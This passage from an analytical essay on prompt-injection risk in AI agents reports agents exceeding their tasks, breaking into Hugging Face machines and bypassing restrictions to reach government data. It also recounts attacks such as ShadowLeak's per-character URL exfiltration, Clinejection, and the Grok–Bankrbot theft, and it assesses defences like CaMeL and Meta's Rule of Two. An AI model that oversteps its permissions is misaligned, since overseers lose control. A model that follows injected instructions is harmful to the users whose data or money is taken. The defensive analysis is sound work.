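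Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 on a standard ten-point scale, but the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure what an attacker could have done, and there was no confirmed harm to customers.

Willison notes that vendors usually respond to such flaws by blocking the route by which stolen data leaves the system, but this can be hard to do. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hostile email made ChatGPT's research agent add data from the user's inbox to a web address and open it. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes how a researcher got round this by putting ready-made addresses in the email, with a set for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT spelled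 out the stolen text by opening them in order. With ten numbered addresses for each of 37 characters, the attacker would need 370. OpenAI closed this route in December 2025, about three months after the researcher reported it.

### Cases from 2026

In December 2025 the developers of Cline, a coding tool, set up an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, its title went straight into the model's prompt, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) tested an attack on a copy of the project. In every test, a title disguised as an error message made the model install a program of his choice. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had been the hardest to hijack in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues.

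The agent had permission to read the code but not change it. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the process that released new versions each night. An attacker could plant files there to steal the keys for publishing Cline.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline's developers acted only when he published it on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong key. On 17 February someone used the key that still worked to release an altered version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users had not asked for. In Cline's own account, *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) reports no stolen user data and calls the impact on users low. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a blog that puts the number of downloads at about 4,000 and states as fact that the attacker got the key through a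 bug report. Khan calls this the most obvious path but says it is unclear whether the attacker took it.

In May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code on the social network X. Grok, X's AI model, reportedly posted a translation in a public reply, which contained a request for a payment bot called Bankrbot to send tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok. Bankrbot sent the tokens, which were worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026). A Bankr developer said that 80% of the funds had come back, which would leave $31,000 to $40,000 missing. CryptoSlate could not check the original post because its author had deleted it.

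An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies, but its developers left that rule out when they rewrote the bot. This made an attack more likely to succeed, because attackers could now reach Bankrbot through Grok. Shortly before the theft, the wallet had also reportedly gained wider powers to transfer money, which increased the harm an attack could do.

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could reset Instagram passwords. By the end of May, instructions for abusing it were circulating on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant would add a new email address to someone else's account as part of an ordinary password reset. Intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Meta said it had fixed the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026)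 describes further complaints the next day. In a notice to the state of Maine, Meta said intruders had probably taken over 20,225 accounts (Roth, 2026, *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*).

The attackers typed their requests into the chat themselves, so this was not a prompt injection. If the assistant had only explained how to reset a password, the same messages would have achieved nothing.

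In December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages with instructions for AI agents to send back the user's login name, the computer's public IP address and the agent's own instructions. The company confirmed this and described it as a measure against automated abuse. An agent with access to a developer's computer could have supplied the data, but *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) found no evidence that any did.

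Attackers have also placed prompt injections on public web pages to target any AI agent that reads them. The security company Forcepoint found ten, including one with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. The report names no victims. Forcepoint's researcher described a browser assistant that can only summarise as "low-risk" and one that can make payments or run commands as a "high-impact target".

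Some attacks work without giving the agent any instructions. *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which researchers planted a product review that copied the internal label of a real button. Browser agents trying to click "Read More" clicked "Buy Now". An agent that could not click would at worst have given a muddled summary.

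### Break-ins without a hostile input

The best-known AI security incidents of 2026 began during tests of AI models. In July about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and ran code on 41 of its production machines. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their own models' break-ins to test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

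Nobody had fed these agents a hostile email or web page, so the first factor in the formula is zero, and the incidents provide no evidence on whether new input channels make agents easier to hijack. A full account of expected harm would need a separate term for harm that agents do without an attacker.

The incidents do bear on severity, because they show what an agent with enough skill and access can do once it goes beyond its task. They suggest that an attacker who hijacked such an agent might be able to do as much damage, but a model that breaks rules to finish its own task may still refuse a stranger's request to do the same.

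The harm was also not always large. In one case an OpenAI agent doing research got round restrictions and reached Australian government data. A cybersecurity executive interviewed in The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) said the damage was limited, although months passed before anyone noticed. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activities, but not necessarily because their systems were damaged. Its criteria for notification, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *What Also Happened*, include cases where a model only "may have" bypassed security controls.

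### Whether severity matters more

Some practitioners would reply that this makes attack success rates a secondary concern. No developer can promise that a model will never obey a hostile instruction, so they would focus on limiting the harm when it does. Willison argues along these lines, noting that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security and advising users to avoid the three-part combination.

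Cline's experience supports this view. Using a model with one of the best records against injections did not protect the project, and the danger came from what the agent could reach. The harm an attack can do also seems to vary more than its likelihood of success. In the competition with 13 models, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. The difference in possible harm between an assistant that summarises a page and one that controls a $200,000 wallet is far larger.

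But published incidents are a biased test. Almost all of them are attacks that worked, because an injection that a model ignored seldom makes the news. They would make severity look decisive even if better models had prevented most of the harm that attackers attempted.

The likelihood of success also mattered in two of the cases. One stolen Instagram account is a small loss to Meta, but the total harm became serious because strangers could repeat the method thousands of times. Bankrbot's old rule against reading Grok's replies would have stopped the theft no matter how much money the wallet held.

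The two factors also affect each other. Higher severity may bring more hostile inputs, as Google expects. Better resistance can raise severity if a company then trusts the assistant with more.

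## Adding a capability without exposing the whole system

Cline's agent had to read strangers' bug reports to sort them, but it could have labelled them without permission to run commands. This suggests an objection to premise 1: the exposure a new capability creates depends on how developers connect it to the rest of the system. If so, a company could give its assistant an inbox or a browser and avoid most of the added risk.

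### Precedents in ordinary software

Web browsers, the usual precedent, gained video, payments and the ability to run large programs inside a page, while their developers limited what an attacker could reach through a flaw. Modern browsers handle web pages in separate processes with few rights, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one of these processes usually needs a second flaw to read the user's files. Developers also write some components in memory-safe languages, which prevent many of the mistakes that let attackers read or overwrite a program's memory.

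Howard's Windows scores illustrate the same principle. Adding Microsoft's web server to Windows raised the score far less after the company redesigned the server.

Databases are a closer parallel to prompt injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a website, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. Websites kept their search boxes and login forms, but the improvement took a decade of breaches. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they do not separate instructions from data.

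### How CaMeL handles one email

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) puts the separation outside the model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a task like asking the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
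2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planning model can't see it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so a stranger may have supplied it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the rule for the mail tool. If the user's rules say the address is trusted, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

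Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoices. The second model may follow it, but it can only return an address, and the program has no step that fetches invoices. The attacker could still make the model return the wrong address, which the check in step 5 is meant to catch. Willison's 2023 design had separate models but did not track where data came from. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this gap to redirect a document.

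*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as *control-flow integrity*, which means the agent can take only the actions in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Hostile text may affect which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new one. Unlike defences inside the model, this guarantee does not require any model to recognise an attack.

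The guarantee covers the assistant's actions but not what it writes. In the contract-deadline scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the hostile email also told the agent to leave the deadline out of its summary. If the plan only involved reading and summarising mail, CaMeL would stop the agent from marking the message as read, but the second model could still omit the deadline if it summarised all the messages together.

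### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

A later test was less favourable to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, though none of 629 attacks against it succeeded. SecureClaw completed 59 tasks and let few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to run it on the benchmark, which may have lowered its score, and they had an interest in their own defence doing better.

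In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through screenshots kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. CaMeL's planning model must prepare for every likely screen without seeing any of them, whereas an ordinary agent looks at the screen before each click.

Restrictions reduce a system's usefulness less when its models are better. Foerster and colleagues found that stronger planning models improved the results substantially, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL tended to lose less usefulness as models became more capable. A better planner can do more within the same restrictions, so capability can help the defender even if it does not make the model better at resisting hostile text.

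### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one example of a wider approach. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to limit agents:

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
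|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may not choose actions outside a fixed list or read their results | Trigger an action on the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | Tool outputs may not change the planned actions | Change the text of an email the user asked for |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not use tools or return free text to a model that can act | Get that document wrongly labelled as an invoice |
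| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not see untrusted text | Corrupt the information that the other model extracts |
| Code then execute (used by CaMeL) | Untrusted text may not change the program the model has written | Corrupt data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The user's original prompt may not remain in view when the model writes its answer | Influence which query the agent runs |

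The patterns make agents more secure but less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that any general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They expect an email assistant to lose little by following a fixed plan, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes or in what order.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of capabilities and leaves the agent's internal design open. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

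- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's three-part combination, but Meta's third property also includes changes such as deleting a file. Meta names Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, as another inspiration. Under Chromium's rule, code should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges.

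A company could apply Meta's rule to its email assistant in any of these ways:

| Property it restricts | How the assistant would work |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders |
| Sensitive access | It works in a test environment without real private data |
| Changes and outside communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft |

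The middle option would make the assistant useless for real mail. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before gaining access to internal systems. Meta warns that the rule does not prevent false information in the agent's answers, and that approval fails if users confirm warnings without reading them.

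### Tasks that depend on what a message says

These restrictions work best if the assistant can decide what to do before it reads anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include a harder email task, in which the user tells the assistant to reply with whatever information the sender requests. The assistant can plan to search the mailbox and write a reply, but the sender's message determines what it looks for. A hidden instruction in that message could make the assistant include confidential information in invisible characters, so even a careful user might approve the reply.

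The disagreement is partly about how common such tasks are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan after reading something. An agent that could never change its plan might still complete the other 94%, so the benchmark can hardly measure how much usefulness this restriction removes. They built 60 tasks that all required new planning and included helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the buyer to log in first. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks, and agents using filters that could not distinguish helpful instructions from attacks completed almost none.

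The researchers chose every task to be difficult in this way, so the results don't show how much an average user would lose. They do show that the loss can be large for an agent that shops or manages a software project.

In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL had to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With policy checks turned off, the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the actions even though the planning model had never read the file. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

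The paper argues that cases like this show a limit of any defence that tracks where information came from. The user has asked the software to treat the stranger's instructions as commands, so their source alone doesn't determine whether the software should obey them. The software must also determine which commands the user would accept. However, the paper reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without becoming less useful, so not every design has to lose performance as CaMeL did.

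### Permissions in practice

Developers ship some of these controls. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists one-time permissions, directories of vetted tools and browsing modes that do not use the user's logins. Another control stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in an address.

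OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate container, which limits the files and programs they can reach. The security company Sophos notes that users must turn this feature on, and that OpenClaw's own documentation says it is not a perfect boundary.

Users also have reasons to loosen controls. In the Frontier Model Forum's discussion of temporary permissions, an assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day is less useful if someone has to grant permission each morning. The Forum also warns that approval requests can create an illusion of oversight if users click through them. Meta expects that some popular uses, such as agents working in the background, will be hard to fit into its rule. A secure design therefore protects the assistant only while users and developers keep its restrictions in place.

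### The complexity of the protection

The protective software also needs maintenance. Tallam and Miller point out that every tool in CaMeL needs its own policy, so a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent rules. They estimate that the second model could take more than ten seconds to process ten emails if it reads them one at a time. Willison notes that a smaller and cheaper model could do this work.

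A program can also leak data without breaking a rule. If it visits a website once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can read the site's access log can learn the number by counting the visits.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents, each using CaMeL, work together. In their test, one agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinating agent had the results summarised, and a third sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database became part of the coordinating agent's instructions to the third agent, which treated it as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

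This supports Schneier's warning that security often fails where two modules meet. But the researchers repaired the gap by adding a separate data channel between agents. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. The tests left out CaMeL's optional security policies, so they checked for protection against changes to the agents' plans but not against every misuse of data.

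Computer use requires more complex plans. In the study by Foerster and colleagues, the average plan had 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo, compared with 213 lines and about 40 branches for computer use. An attacker can steer the agent into one of these existing branches. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it because its plan includes closing such notices. A rule for the mail tool can check the recipient, but a rule for clicking has little to check because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious site.

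### The NCSC and OpenAI on what remains

In December 2025, the NCSC and OpenAI both said that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. They make overlapping recommendations but prioritize different measures.

For the NCSC, David C compares a language model to a *confused deputy*, a program with special rights that someone without those rights tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He recommends designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed:

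- Use ordinary software to limit what the model can do.
- When the model reads someone's text, reduce its rights to those of that person.
- Mark untrusted text to make attacks harder, but do not rely on lists of forbidden phrases.
- Record tool calls and investigate failures, which may be an attacker's early attempts.
- If the remaining risk is unacceptable, consider not using a language model.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about an agent that can act in the user's browser. OpenAI puts more emphasis on finding attacks and training the model to resist them. It trained an automated attacker that tries an injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and improves the attack. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.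 OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the agent and improve the safeguards around it.

OpenAI advises users to browse without logging in where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. It also says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. CaMeL shows that software can guarantee some properties, but Foerster and colleagues' results show that this can substantially reduce the performance of an agent that works through a screen.

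The NCSC's rule on rights would remove the email assistant's mail tool while the model was reading a stranger's message. OpenAI's approach would keep the tool and ask the user to confirm before sending. This keeps the assistant more useful, but if an injection succeeds, the user has to notice it in the confirmation request.
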